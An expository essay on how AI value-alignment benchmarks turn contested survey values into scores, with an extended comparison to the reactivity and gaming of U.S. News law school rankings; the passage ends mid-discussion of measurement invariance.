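# How Alignment Benchmarks Turn Contested Values into Scores

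## What a value benchmark is and what it means to put values on one scale

A value benchmark is a fixed set of questions or scenarios, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to rate how closely an AI model's answers match a stated set of values. The values may be those of a country, a community or a written code. Most of the examples below concern countries and report a quantity called cultural alignment, which is how closely a model's answers resemble those common in a named culture. In practice, this usually means comparing them with a country's survey answers. Value benchmarks take their format from tests of mathematics and programming, where every question has a right answer, and apply it to questions on which people disagree.

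### From a survey answer to a score

One such question is whether abortion is ever justifiable. Interviewers for the World Values Survey, which questioned 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, ask respondents to rate abortion from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Of the 2,145 people surveyed in the Netherlands in 2022, 719 (33.5%) chose 10, 207 chose 5, and 96 (4.5%) chose 1 (World Values Survey, 2024). Of the 3,200 people surveyed in Indonesia in 2018, 2,597 (81.2%) chose 1 (World Values Survey, 2023). These are raw counts, not weighted to make the samples resemble the populations, but the contrast is far too large for weighting to remove. The mean answer is about 7.6 in the Netherlands and 1.6 in Indonesia.

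Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, put the same question and nine others from the survey to four language models. Their prompt told the model to consider adults living in a named country and to give the probability that one of them would choose each of the ten points. They asked ten times, averaged the ten distributions, and calculated the expected value by multiplying each point on the scale by its probability and adding the results. This gives a number on the same 1 to 10 scale as a national survey mean. The models' answers averaged 4.14, compared with 3.23 for the survey's pooled respondents.

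To combine abortion with the other items, Daryani and colleagues had to get rid of the units. They subtracted the pooled survey mean from each value and divided by the standard deviation, which for abortion is 2.81 points. The models' 4.14 becomes

$$(4.14 - 3.23)/2.81 \approx 0.32,$$

or about a third of a standard deviation on the permissive side. By the same sum the Dutch mean becomes roughly 1.57 and the Indonesian mean roughly −0.59. They then averaged the abortion figure with seven others, including the importance of God, national pride and whether children should learn obedience. This average is a country's position on one axis of the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, a chart that political scientists use to place societies between traditional and secular-rational values. Five further components, among them happiness and trust in other people, give the position on a second axis, from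 "survival" to "self-expression" values.

The score is the straight-line distance on this map between the model's version of a country and the surveyed country, averaged over 40 countries. Gemini 3.6 Flash came first at 0.153, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.177, GPT-5.5 at 0.193 and Qwen3.6-Plus at 0.238. For scale, the average country sits 0.40 from the centre of the map. A reader can't tell from the ranking alone that the gap between first and second place is small enough to be chance, or work out from 0.153 what Gemini answered about abortion in the Netherlands. The score leaves out the abortion question for Egypt, Peru and Turkey because too many answers are missing from at least one round of the survey there.

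### The parts of a benchmark

The example has the four parts of any ranked benchmark, each of which somebody chooses: a dataset of questions, a set of reference answers, a metric that turns the gap between a model's answer and the reference into a number, and a ranking of models by that number.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) considered a question on abortion and a similar one on homosexuality, but chose a different item because both run a higher risk of triggering a model's safety filters or a refusal. That is a sensible reason for a researcher who needs usable data, but it means that some of the most divisive questions can drop out of a test of values because of how developers have trained the models, however important those questions are to the culture. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) kept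 controversial items among its 101 questions but left out those on life satisfaction, health and local political parties, which make little sense to ask a machine.

The reference answers in a value benchmark come from a reference population, the people whose judgments the benchmark treats as the standard, rather than from an answer key as in a mathematics test. Wedgwood and colleagues use the weighted share of respondents who chose each option and exclude anyone who gave no substantive answer. Excluding these people is normal survey practice, but it is not neutral. In the Dutch file, 245 people either said they did not know or have no usable answer on record, more than twice as many as said "never". Excluding those 245 raises the share answering "always" from 33.5% to 37.8%.

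The two studies also differ in their metric. Daryani and colleagues compare averages. Wedgwood and colleagues compare the model's answer with the whole spread of human answers. For ordered options they use the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far along the scale people would have to move for the two to match. Their headline figure is how much closer a model gets to a country's answers when the prompt mentions that country. With prompts asking how someone from the country would answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 0.075 and GPT-5.4 scores 0.073. But Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79.0% of the questions, and GPT-5.4 to 96.7%. Which model ranks first depends on whether a refusal should lower the score, so any ranking involves a decision about refusals, even if nobody discusses it.

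### Commensuration

*Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) gave sociologists their standard term, commensuration, for comparing different things according to a common metric. Prices are the most familiar case, and school grades and cost-benefit analyses work the same way. Commensuration turns differences of kind into differences of amount, as happened to the abortion question on its way to the league table. Dutch and Indonesian views of abortion are six points apart on the scale, although they belong to different legal and religious traditions and people in the two countries may not even mean the same thing by "justifiable".

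The cultural map also averages unlike questions, which sets a rate of exchange between them. If a model rates a country's acceptance of abortion 0.91 points too high, the abortion component moves 0.32 standard deviations toward the secular pole. The error cancels out, leaving the country's coordinate correct, if the model also rates the importance of God about one point too high on its own ten-point scale, or understates by 16 percentage points the share of people who want children to learn independence. The figures that Daryani and colleagues publish show a similar pattern, with the models' average for abortion 0.32 standard deviations above the pooled survey mean and their average for independence 0.30 below it. (The comparison is loose, since countries with larger samples count for more in the pooled mean.) Nobody involved argued for this rate of exchange, which follows from equal weighting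 and from how widely respondents' answers varied on each question. Daryani and colleagues have a decent reason for equal weights, because the same calculation then applies to people and models, and any gap comes from the answers and not from the scoring.

Commensuration discards information. The Dutch mean of 7.6 would be the same if every respondent had chosen 7 or 8, but arguments about abortion would be very different in such a society. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, finds the same loss of information in AI companies' charts from 2022. OpenAI reported a single "win rate" that merged many people's preferences, and Anthropic reported one accuracy score for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together. Johnson wants evaluators to publish distributions instead of single verdicts. But a distribution for each of 101 questions in each of 13 settings is hard to read and harder to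 act on, whereas a reader who has never seen the questionnaire can compare four distances in a few seconds. Mennicken and Espeland (2019), in *What's New with Numbers*, observe that indices and rankings, which they describe with the accounting scholar Michael Power's phrase "measures of measures", often circulate far from where people made them. They still seem precise as they circulate, whether or not they are.

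Espeland and Stevens analyse commensuration as a form of power. Whoever sets the metric decides which differences matter before the argument begins, and people whose concerns do not fit must translate them or go unheard. A respondent who thinks abortion is wrong except to save the mother's life has to turn that view into a number from 1 to 10. One who thinks a survey should not ask about abortion is recorded as missing data. But this power does not always favour the strong. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared five OpenAI models with nationally representative survey data and found that all five resembled English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Without a common metric, the complaint that these models are culturally biased would have rested on anecdotes.

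Sometimes people refuse to put a thing on a common scale and call it incommensurable, and refusing can be a way of valuing it. A parent who could name a fair price for a child would have misunderstood what being a parent involves, and people say similar things about friendship and sacred places. Espeland's book *The Struggle for Water* (1998) describes the Yavapai of Fort McDowell in Arizona, who would not sell their land for a planned dam because the land was part of who they were. They also objected to the government including it in a comparison of costs and benefits. Their refusal was partly strategic, since a group that accepts such a comparison also accepts that a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh its land. Philosophers dispute whether any values truly lack a common measure, but the sociological point is only that people treat some values as if they do.

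### Why institutions want numbers

The historian Theodore Porter gave the best-known explanation of the demand for numbers in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the one work that practically everyone in the field cites, according to Berman and Hirschman's *The Sociology of Quantification*. Porter argues that quantification is a response to distrust of personal judgment. Experts with secure standing, such as the state engineers of nineteenth-century France, could rely on their own discretion. The United States Army Corps of Engineers, by contrast, turned cost-benefit analysis into a strict routine under pressure from hostile railroads, utilities and rival agencies. When an official follows fixed rules of calculation, the decision looks like nobody's personal choice, and strangers can check the calculation. An AI developer is in much the same position when it assures a foreign ministry of education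 that its model respects local values. The ministry has little reason to take the company's word, but it seems that either side could compute the model's distance from the national survey.

Drawing on several studies of human rights indicators and measures of social value, Berman and Hirschman identify a drawback of this trust. People can see the political and technical choices behind a number while they are fighting to establish it, but they lose sight of those choices once the number is settled and others start to use it. Berman and Hirschman also describe the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's idea of "data inertia", meaning that the data people already have shape what they go on to measure. Value benchmarks seem to be a clear example. Daryani and colleagues, Wedgwood and colleagues, Johnson, and *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* all rely on the World Values Survey, which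 has national samples and multiple-choice answers ready to use, though its questions were written before anyone thought of putting them to a machine.

### What can go wrong once people use the score

Reactivity is a change in how people or organisations behave because they are being measured. American law schools, for instance, reorganised themselves around a magazine's rankings. Reactivity can be welcome, since a developer who sees a poor score for Thailand may hire Thai speakers. Gaming is the unwelcome kind, in which someone raises the score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. The survey's tables are public, so a developer could train a model to reproduce them whenever a prompt looks like a survey item, without changing how the model talks to a pregnant teenager in Jakarta.

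Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once it becomes a target. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, made a narrower claim about monetary policy in 1975, that a statistical regularity tends to break down when the authorities try to use it for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1979 that the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more it attracts corruption, and that this pressure also damages the activity the indicator was supposed to monitor. The general wording most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities. These claims are related but involve different mechanisms.

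Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. A score can lack it even if nobody has gamed the test. In the study by Daryani and colleagues, Gemini's average distance from the surveyed countries was 0.153 when the prompt named the country and 0.532 when it named none. The smaller figure is better evidence that Gemini can predict what people in a given country tend to say than that it shares their values, since a model with quite different leanings could make the same predictions. The larger figure isn't a clean measure of the model's own values either, because one fixed position cannot be close to 40 scattered countries. Even a model at the exact centre of the map would score about 0.40.

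### Why it matters that the values are contested

Arithmetic tests also suffer from gaming and poor validity, but arithmetic has a way to settle disputes. If two people disagree over whether 17 × 24 is 408, they can work it through again or ask someone competent, and if the answer key is wrong, the publisher corrects it. Two people who disagree about whether abortion is justifiable may agree on every medical and legal fact and still have no procedure they both accept for settling the question. Wedgwood and colleagues illustrate the contrast by asking whether a 20-year-old American woman is old enough to drive. That question has one answer, and a model should give it whether it is playing her, advising her or describing her. For questions of value, it is not clear that the answers in those three roles should agree.

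A survey can establish what Dutch adults told interviewers in 2022, with ordinary sampling error. A value benchmark substitutes this factual question for the disputed moral one. Wedgwood and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that a positive score does not make a model "correct" in any broader moral or political sense, and that nobody should treat the survey answers as a social ideal. Someone who believes in moral truths will add that majorities can be wrong about them. A cultural relativist may be more comfortable with the substitution, but then has to explain which Dutch people make up the culture, given that 719 of them answered "always" and 96 answered "never". People also disagree about whether a model in the Netherlands should answer as most Dutch people would, answer as its user would, or decline to give an opinion on abortion at all, and a distance of 0.153 does not help settle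 that question of value.

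## What rankings did to law schools and universities

American law schools are the best-documented case of reactivity. U.S. News & World Report first ranked them in 1987 and has done so every year since 1990. People disagree about what makes a good law school, much as they disagree about the values in a value benchmark. A school can train corporate lawyers, public defenders or scholars, and it can recruit students with excellent records or help students with modest ones improve a great deal. The magazine still gives each school a single overall rank, and researchers have had more than thirty years to study how schools respond.

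### The study and the formula

Sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied the law school rankings and published their main results in the article *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) and the book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016). Espeland also co-wrote the article that gave sociologists the term commensuration. In the interview *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), she recalls choosing law schools partly because the rankings were still fairly new, so long-serving staff could describe life before and after them. Several schools liked the idea of the research but refused to take part.

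By the mid-2000s the pair had conducted 135 in-depth interviews with deans, admissions and career staff, and faculty from more than 50 schools. The book draws on more than 200 interviews, including some with students. The pair also visited schools, attended professional meetings and read what applicants wrote to one another online. For a statistical test, *Do Rankings Matter?* (Sauder and Lancaster, 2006) matched the rankings with admissions data from 1996 to 2003.

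The formula changed little in those years. The table compares the 2003 weights with the current ones. The 2003 weights come from Sauder and Lancaster, and the current ones come from Above the Law's *End of an Era* (2026), except for the library item, which comes from TaxProf Blog (2025).

| Component | Weight in 2003 (%) | Weight in 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation among academics | 25 | 12.5 |
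| Reputation among lawyers and judges | 15 | 12.5 |
| Median admission test score | 12.5 | 5 |
| Median undergraduate grades | 10 | 4 |
| Acceptance rate | 2.5 | 1 |
| Graduates in work | 18 | 33 |
| Passing the bar exam | 2 | 25 |
| Spending per student | 11.25 | 0 |
| Student–faculty ratio | 3 | 5 |
| Library | 0.75 | 2 |

In 2003 the magazine added up the weighted components and rescaled the totals so that the top school scored 100. If Yale led with 22 points and Alabama had 10.4, Alabama's published score would be 100 × 10.4/22, or 47.3. The magazine gave the 50 highest scorers a numbered rank. It divided the other 130 or so into three tiers and listed each tier alphabetically.

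Published weights can mislead readers about what drives a ranking. Sauder and Lancaster cite a 1998 analysis by Stephen Klein and Laura Hamilton, who found that the median score on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) accounted for 90% of the differences in rank, although its official weight was only 12.5%. Schools with high scores also tended to have strong reputations, high grades and well-paid graduates, so a dean trying to raise a school's rank had good reason to start with the LSAT.

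### How a ranking changes the schools it ranks

Espeland and Sauder explain reactivity by two mechanisms. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people make a claim true by believing it and acting on it. Their 2007 article describes several ways this happens with rankings. Applicants choose higher-ranked schools, whose students then have better scores. Professors and lawyers who fill in the reputation survey know little about most of the schools on it, and may rely on last year's ranking. University leaders give money to a school that is rising or threaten one that is falling. A school that organises itself around the formula becomes more like the school the formula describes. One administrator whose school had dropped to the third tier told Sauder and Lancaster that students and employers now asked why they should bother with it, which brought in weaker students and made recovery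 harder.

The evidence that rankings influence later reputation surveys is mixed. Stake and Alexeev found signs of "echo effects" among the academics and lawyers who answer the survey, mainly for lower-ranked schools, using data bought from the magazine. An earlier study by Richard Schmalbeck, discussed by Sauder and Lancaster, found that a fall in rank did not lower a school's reputation score the next year.

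Commensuration is the other mechanism. U.S. News applied one formula to every school instead of setting aside those with a different purpose, such as preparing students for public service. Espeland points out in the interview with Ossandón that this put every school in an exact relation to every other. A school that hasn't changed can still fall in the rankings because a rival has hired more of its own graduates. Sauder adds that deans could talk at length about what made their schools special, but found that outsiders wanted to talk about the ranking.

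### Money, work and numbers

Espeland and Sauder report that schools responded to rankings by moving resources, redefining jobs and gaming the figures. In *Rating the Rankings* (2009), they report that many schools spent more on scholarships for applicants with high test scores and less on scholarships for those in financial need. The way a median works helps explain why. Suppose a class has 200 students, of whom 98 scored 165 or more on the LSAT and 102 scored 164. The median is 164. If the school uses scholarships to replace three of the 164s with three 165s, the median rises to 165, although 197 of the students are the same. A school in this position may therefore offer a large scholarship to an applicant who scored 165 and nothing to one who scored 164.

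Rival schools can make the same calculation, and Henderson and Morriss (2006), in *Student Quality as Measured by LSAT Scores*, compare the result to an arms race in which schools spend more and more for positions that only one of them can hold, and students pay for it through higher tuition. Many schools also sent glossy brochures to the people who fill in the reputation survey, which could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. One dean told Espeland and Sauder that such mailings went straight into the recycling.

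Rankings also changed people's jobs. Career advisers described spending much more time finding out whether every graduate had work, and less time counselling students or talking to employers. Some felt torn when a graduate had a poor offer near the reporting date, because waiting for a better job would count against the school. Admissions staff came under similar pressure over test scores. Sauder recalls interviewees who knew of colleagues fired for weak numbers, and says that people who were good at managing numbers were taking over these posts.

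In 2002 Dale Whitman, acting president of the Association of American Law Schools, listed several tactics for gaming the rankings. They included encouraging hopeless applicants to apply, so that the school could reject them and look selective, and giving unemployed graduates temporary jobs. In 2011 the New York Times reporter David Segal reported that Georgetown's law school had emailed graduates who were still looking for work to offer three new posts in its admissions office, at $20 an hour for six weeks from 1 February. Schools had to report which graduates were employed in mid-February. Georgetown said it was helping graduates in a bad market. That may well be true, but the posts would have counted as employment whatever the motive.

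Schools could also improve their figures through accounting. Alex Wellen reported in the same newspaper in 2005 that the University of Illinois had counted its legal databases towards spending per student at their market value of $8.78 million, many times what it paid for them. Some schools moved admitted students with low scores into part-time programmes, which the formula excluded. U.S. News began to count part-time students in 2009, and George Washington University, which had a large evening programme, fell from 20th to 28th. The change closed a loophole but also penalised a school for running classes that people with jobs could attend.

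### How much a change in rank moves applicants

Sauder and Lancaster's statistical model covers 174 schools and compares each one with itself over time, which removes the influence of fixed traits such as location or long-standing fame. Within the top 50, a rise of one place brought nearly 19 more applications. It also raised the share of applicants with an LSAT score of 160 or above by 0.13 percentage points, and the share of admitted students who enrolled by 0.18 points. Being in the top tier brought roughly 177 more applications than being in the bottom tier. The three lower tiers did not differ significantly from one another in applications, although deans in those tiers worried a great deal about moving between them.

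Much of the movement that applicants responded to was noise. About 68% of the numbered schools changed rank in a typical year, because scores near the middle were so close that a trivial change could move a school several places. Wisconsin fell much further in 1997, from 23rd to 43rd. Its applications then dropped 20%, from 1,915 to 1,536, while the average top-tier school lost 9%. The number of its applicants with LSAT scores of 160 or more fell from 614 to 444.

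For a ranking to fulfil itself, the weaker applicant pool must also lower the school's next rank. Sauder and Lancaster estimate that one extra percentage point of high scorers among the applicants raises a school by 0.47 of a place. Multiplying their two estimates gives the strength of the loop:

$$0.13 \times 0.47 \approx 0.06.$$

By this calculation, a school that drops ten places by bad luck loses a further 0.6 of a place through its applicants. Sauder and Lancaster describe a spiral that compounds over time, but the decline in these figures is small and gradual. Trustees, donors and reputation surveys could add to it, but the model doesn't measure their effects.

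Studies of undergraduate colleges support the claim that rankings affect how many students apply, and show that the effect depends heavily on presentation. *Salience in Quality Disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2013) found that rising one place increased applications by about 1% when U.S. News printed explicit ranks, but found no effect when the magazine listed colleges alphabetically with the same kind of data. The first page of the printed guide ended at 50th place, and the economist Daniel Hickman and his co-authors estimate that applications drop by 2% to 6% when a college falls just outside the top 50, with no matching drop in quality.

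Two recent studies of law schools suggest otherwise. Rothstein and Yoon (2024), in *Rankings without U.S. News*, analysed where every applicant between 1988 and 2017 enrolled, given their offers. Students strongly preferred a handful of the most selective schools, but outside that group they drew no meaningful distinction between schools with nearby ranks. Frye and Ryan (2025), in *The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings*, compared each school's change in rank with the change in its entering class's grades and test scores a year later. If students follow the rankings, the two should move together. For changes in rank between 2014 and 2021, the correlations were close to zero, ranging from −0.12 to 0.09.

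Frye and Ryan conclude that law schools can safely ignore the rankings. That seems too strong, since they measure the class a school enrolled rather than who wanted to attend. A school that falls in the rankings and spends heavily on scholarships to hold its median will show no decline in student quality, so a correlation near zero could also result from deans reacting strongly. Frye and Ryan partly recognise this when they note that deans may reshape a class after a fall. Still, taken with Rothstein and Yoon's result, their finding suggests that deans have feared small changes in rank more than most applicants' choices would justify.

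### False data, and a ranker under pressure

The practices described so far were lawful, but schools can also report false numbers when a ranking relies on data they supply themselves. In 2012 the American Bar Association fined the University of Illinois law school $250,000 for publishing false test scores and grades for several entering classes.

The most serious case was at Temple University's business school in Philadelphia. U.S. News ranked its online MBA first from 2015 to 2018. The school had told the magazine that all its new online students had taken the standard business admission test, when only about a fifth had. Prosecutors argued that the former dean had used the false data to deceive applicants, students and donors. In November 2021 a federal jury convicted him of conspiracy and wire fraud, and in 2022 a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and a $250,000 fine. Two colleagues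 had pleaded guilty. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 2023.

In February 2022, Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia University, published an analysis that exposed errors in the figures behind Columbia's second place in the U.S. News ranking of national universities. Columbia had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students, but Thaddeus used the university's own class directory to put the share between 63% and 67%. That September, Columbia admitted that it had relied on outdated or incorrect methods and gave a figure of 57.2%. U.S. News moved it to 18th. The fall of 16 places doesn't reflect the errors alone, because Columbia had declined to submit new data and the magazine filled gaps from other sources. The jury in the Temple case found that staff there had lied, but nobody has shown that Columbia's staff did. In both cases, someone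 reading the ranking before the errors were exposed could not have told that the figures were wrong.

The people who run a ranking can come under pressure as well. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked about 190 economies by how easy their rules made running a company, and governments took it seriously. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered his officials to lift Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018. The Bank suspended the report in 2020 after finding irregularities in its data, and its board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reported in September 2021 that staff had changed China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from senior management, while the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital. The changes lifted China from 85th place in the draft to 78th, the same as the year before. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, denied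 any wrongdoing. The Bank ended *Doing Business* that month. Its successor, *Business Ready*, gives scores by topic and has no overall ranking, so a government has no single position to bargain over.

### What resistance achieved

For a long time, law schools protested the rankings but kept taking part in them. In 2003, 178 of the 186 deans of accredited schools signed a letter warning applicants against the rankings, and the Law School Admission Council sent it to everyone who registered for the LSAT. In 2007, twelve colleges refused to fill in the magazine's reputation survey. Espeland tells Ossandón that the deans' efforts failed because the deans could not control where people applied. Applicants are the least powerful people in legal education, but they kept reading the magazine, and their combined choices affected each school's figures.

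Yale, which had always ranked first, withdrew from the rankings in November 2022, and Harvard followed the same day. About forty other schools joined them over the next few months. Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, objected that the formula devalued public-interest careers and need-based aid. For example, it gave little credit for graduates whose fellowships Yale paid for. In January 2023 U.S. News announced that it would cut the weight of the reputation survey and give full credit for long-term fellowships that a school funds. Its new formula also dropped spending per student and more than halved the weight of test scores and grades. But the magazine kept ranking every school, using data that schools must publish to keep their accreditation.

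So the boycott changed the formula but did not end the ranking. FindLaw reports that 157 of almost 200 schools responded to confirm or correct their data for the 2026 edition. Yale lost first place that year for the first time. TaxProf Blog's *2026-27 U.S. News Law School Peer Reputation Rankings and Overall Rankings* (2026) lists Stanford first, Yale and Chicago tied for second, and Harvard sixth. Berkeley ranked 16th overall, although academics rate its reputation tied for fifth.

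The fellowship rule has tightened again. Under the rules TaxProf Blog (2026) reproduces, a job that the law school funds earns only partial credit. This removes much of the reward for a tactic like Georgetown's, but it also counts against the fellowships Yale was defending. The formula adjusts for length and hours but otherwise treats a six-week post in the admissions office and a year with a legal aid charity as the same general kind of job, and telling them apart properly would take someone's judgment.

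The greater weight on job and exam results is probably an improvement for applicants. But Frye and Ryan point out that these results vary more from year to year than reputation does, so ranks now change more. They suspect that U.S. News wanted this, because deans pay attention to a ranking that moves, but they offer no direct evidence of the magazine's motives.

Scientists have resisted a different number, the journal impact factor, which is roughly the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles. The 2013 San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) asks universities and funders not to use the impact factor to judge individual researchers or papers. The Leiden Manifesto, which Diana Hicks and four colleagues published in *Nature* in 2015, is less opposed to measurement. Its ten principles include using numbers to support expert judgment, measuring performance against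 an institution's own mission, letting the people evaluated check their data, and avoiding false precision.

Thousands of organisations have signed DORA, but signing requires little of them. A 2019 study by Erin McKiernan and colleagues examined the documents that 129 American and Canadian universities used in promotion and tenure decisions. Documents from 40% of the research-intensive universities mentioned the impact factor or something close to it, usually with approval. A few institutions have gone further than signing. Utrecht University stopped using the impact factor in hiring and promotion, and in 2023 it declined to give its data to the Times Higher Education world ranking.

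### The case for rankings and the doubts about reactivity

An applicant about to borrow a large sum for law school knows much less about the school than the people who run it. Before the rankings, applicants with lawyers in the family could ask them for advice, while everyone else had brochures and perhaps an adviser. U.S. News complained in 1990 that it was easier to compare compact-disc players than professional schools, and that some educators liked it that way. One of the few deans who supported the rankings told researchers on Espeland and Sauder's project that deans could once make grand claims about a programme, but now there were numbers to check those claims against. A school whose graduates fail the bar exam or find no work is under more pressure to improve when its results are published beside other schools' than when only the dean worries about them. Jobs and exam results now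 make up 58% of the formula, so that pressure is more closely tied to what students need than it was in 2003.

The legal scholar Russell Korobkin, as summarised by Sauder and Lancaster, argues that rankings are useful mainly because they bring the strongest students and the most demanding employers to the same schools. Accuracy hardly matters for this purpose, because any agreed order would work. The sociologists Elena Esposito and David Stark similarly argued in 2019 that people consult rankings less to learn the truth about a school than to learn what everyone else is looking at. If they are right, a better formula would do little to reduce a ranking's influence. But Korobkin's argument covers only the matching of students with employers, so it doesn't justify what schools spend on scholarships, brochures and temporary jobs to improve their rank. Stake and Alexeev also found no evidence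 that employers respond to changes in rank.

The research is also open to doubt. Interviews show what administrators believe caused their decisions, and a dean who has cut need-based aid has a motive to blame the rankings. Researchers cannot compare ranked law schools with similar unranked ones, because U.S. News ranks every accredited school. Schools also faced a fall in applications. Sauder and Lancaster estimate that the average school received over 600 fewer in 2000 than in 1996, and schools short of applicants might well have offered good students more discounts even without rankings. The detailed cases are harder to explain without the rankings. It is difficult to see why a school would enter its databases at market value, or give professors leave in spring because U.S. News counted them in the fall, except to improve a figure.

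In the interview with Ossandón, Espeland says that her and Sauder's model of reactivity understates how much numbers help create what they measure. Sauder says he thinks of reactivity as a set of concepts and not really as a model. The deans they studied remembered life before the rankings, and he wonders whether newer deans, who take the job expecting to manage a rank, still feel torn between the ranking and the school.

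Law schools may also be an extreme case. Half a dozen prominent publications rank business schools, and Espeland and Sauder found that business schools had more freedom as a result. *Strategic Disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2014) examined which rankings 240 MBA programmes displayed on their websites. Those that did badly in U.S. News were more likely to advertise a certification from the Princeton Review, another publisher of college guides. A dean with several rankings to choose from can tolerate a bad result in one, though Temple's case shows that the temptation to cheat remains.

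### Conditions that made reactivity strong

The list below is based on comparing cases, because no study has isolated the effect of each condition. Anyone who publishes a score, including on an AI leaderboard, can check how many of the conditions apply.

- One ranking dominates, and those it covers cannot point to a respected alternative.
- It puts organisations with different purposes on one scale, where a rise for one means a fall for another.
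- Small or random differences in the score change the published position, especially near a visible line such as the top 50.
- Outsiders who control money, applications or jobs act on the position, or the people measured believe that they do.
- The position affects later inputs to the score, as when applicants or survey respondents follow last year's ranking.
- Changing a figure costs less than improving what it stands for.
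- The organisations supply their own data, and nobody independent checks it.
- Someone inside the organisation can lose a job or a budget over the result.

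## Choosing whose values count as the standard

The designers of a value benchmark must first decide whose answers a model should match. The prompts, formula and ranking can only show how close a model comes to that standard. Law school rankings start from more agreement. Deans fought U.S. News over its weights, but hardly any of them disputed that graduates should find work and pass the bar exam.

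### Where a definition ends an argument

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators of generative AI should borrow a framework from the social sciences, where researchers have spent decades measuring disputed ideas such as democracy and ideology. The framework has four levels. The background concept is the full range of meanings people give a term. The systematised concept is one explicit definition chosen from that range, including what would count as evidence of it. The instrument is what researchers use to collect that evidence, such as questions, annotator instructions and scoring rules. The measurement is the resulting number.

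The background concept of "Dutch values" covers whatever a Calvinist farmer, a Surinamese-Dutch nurse and a populist politician would each say the phrase means. A designer might systematise it as the average answers that adults living in the Netherlands gave to ten survey questions in 2022. The prompt and the distance formula are the instrument, and the distance is the measurement. The designer decides what counts as Dutch values when writing the definition, so a better prompt would not resolve the disagreement with someone who thinks the phrase refers to the principles in the Dutch constitution.

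Wallach and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers often go straight from a broad concept to a test for it, without first defining the concept precisely. Crowd workers for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, had only a loose definition of a stereotype. They had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation counts as one, and may have decided differently from one another. If designers write the definition out separately, people who can't audit the code can still object to the definition. This matters for value benchmarks because the people with the best grounds for objecting are often not programmers.

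*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 influential papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values. The papers rely heavily on preferences instead, such as which of two responses a rater picked.

### National surveys and the maps drawn from them

National surveys are the usual standard for cultural alignment. The World Values Survey has questioned random samples of adults in waves since 1981. The Pew Research Center's polls have similar strengths and follow current politics more closely. Santurkar and colleagues used the Pew polls in 2023 to compare models with groups inside the United States. Besides being convenient, surveys give some say in the standard to people who would never volunteer to label data for an AI company.

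Many benchmarks use a summary of the survey instead of the answers themselves. The best-known summary is the Inglehart–Welzel map. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart derived its two axes by factor analysis, which finds sets of questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. For example, people who say God is very important in their lives are also more likely to say that abortion is never justifiable. Each question gets a loading, a number for how strongly it goes with the rest of its set. Weighting a respondent's answers by these loadings gives their score on the axis, and a country's position is the average of its respondents' scores.

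Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, started from a much narrower group, the employees of IBM. He based his dimensions, published in 1980, on a questionnaire they answered. *Religiosity, neutrality, fairness, skepticism, and societal tranquility* describes how he mixed theory with statistics. He built "uncertainty avoidance" around a question about how often employees felt nervous at work, then looked for other questions that correlated with it. A factor analysis of 14 questions about work goals gave him "individualism" and "masculinity". Hofstede defended using a single company by arguing that its staff had similar jobs and training everywhere, so any remaining differences should come from national culture.

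Researchers who want fresh data can use his Values Survey Module, which has four questions for each dimension. In the 2013 version, a country's individualism score is

$$35(m_4 - m_1) + 35(m_9 - m_6) + c,$$

where each $m$ is the country's mean answer on a scale from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little importance), and $c$ is a constant. The four questions ask about job security ($m_4$), time for personal life ($m_1$), having a job that family and friends respect ($m_9$) and interesting work ($m_6$). A country therefore counts as individualist if its people care more about free time and interesting work than about security and respect.

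Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, tested three of these scales on 22,863 people in 57 countries. They calculated Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when the questions in a scale rank the countries in much the same order. Researchers usually want at least 0.70. Individualism scored 0.04, indulgence 0.31 and power distance −0.71, which means that countries that scored high on some power distance questions tended to score low on others. The new country scores also correlated only weakly with Hofstede's published ones (0.17 to 0.28). Four-fifths of the participants were students, which is a fair objection to the test, but no alpha rose above 0.37 even when the analysis included only young female students, to get the kind of uniform sample Hofstede recommended. His published scores for individualism and power distance still include those from the 1980 study. So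 a benchmark that puts the 2013 questions to a model and compares the result with the published scores is comparing two measures that correlate only weakly.

The choice of framework also matters. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews fourteen tests of language models' values and points out that scores on Hofstede's dimensions, the Inglehart–Welzel map and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic values cannot be converted into one another. Its own benchmark offers a model pairs of defensible actions and reports how often the model chooses one side, with no answer key or named reference population. This describes the model, but a ministry cannot use it to judge whether the model suits its country, and somebody still had to choose the two axes.

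### Whether a question means the same thing everywhere

All of these comparisons assume that people in different countries understand the questions in the same way. Survey researchers call this measurement invariance, and they test for it with a model of how attitudes produce answers:

$$x = \tau + \lambda\eta + \varepsilon.$$

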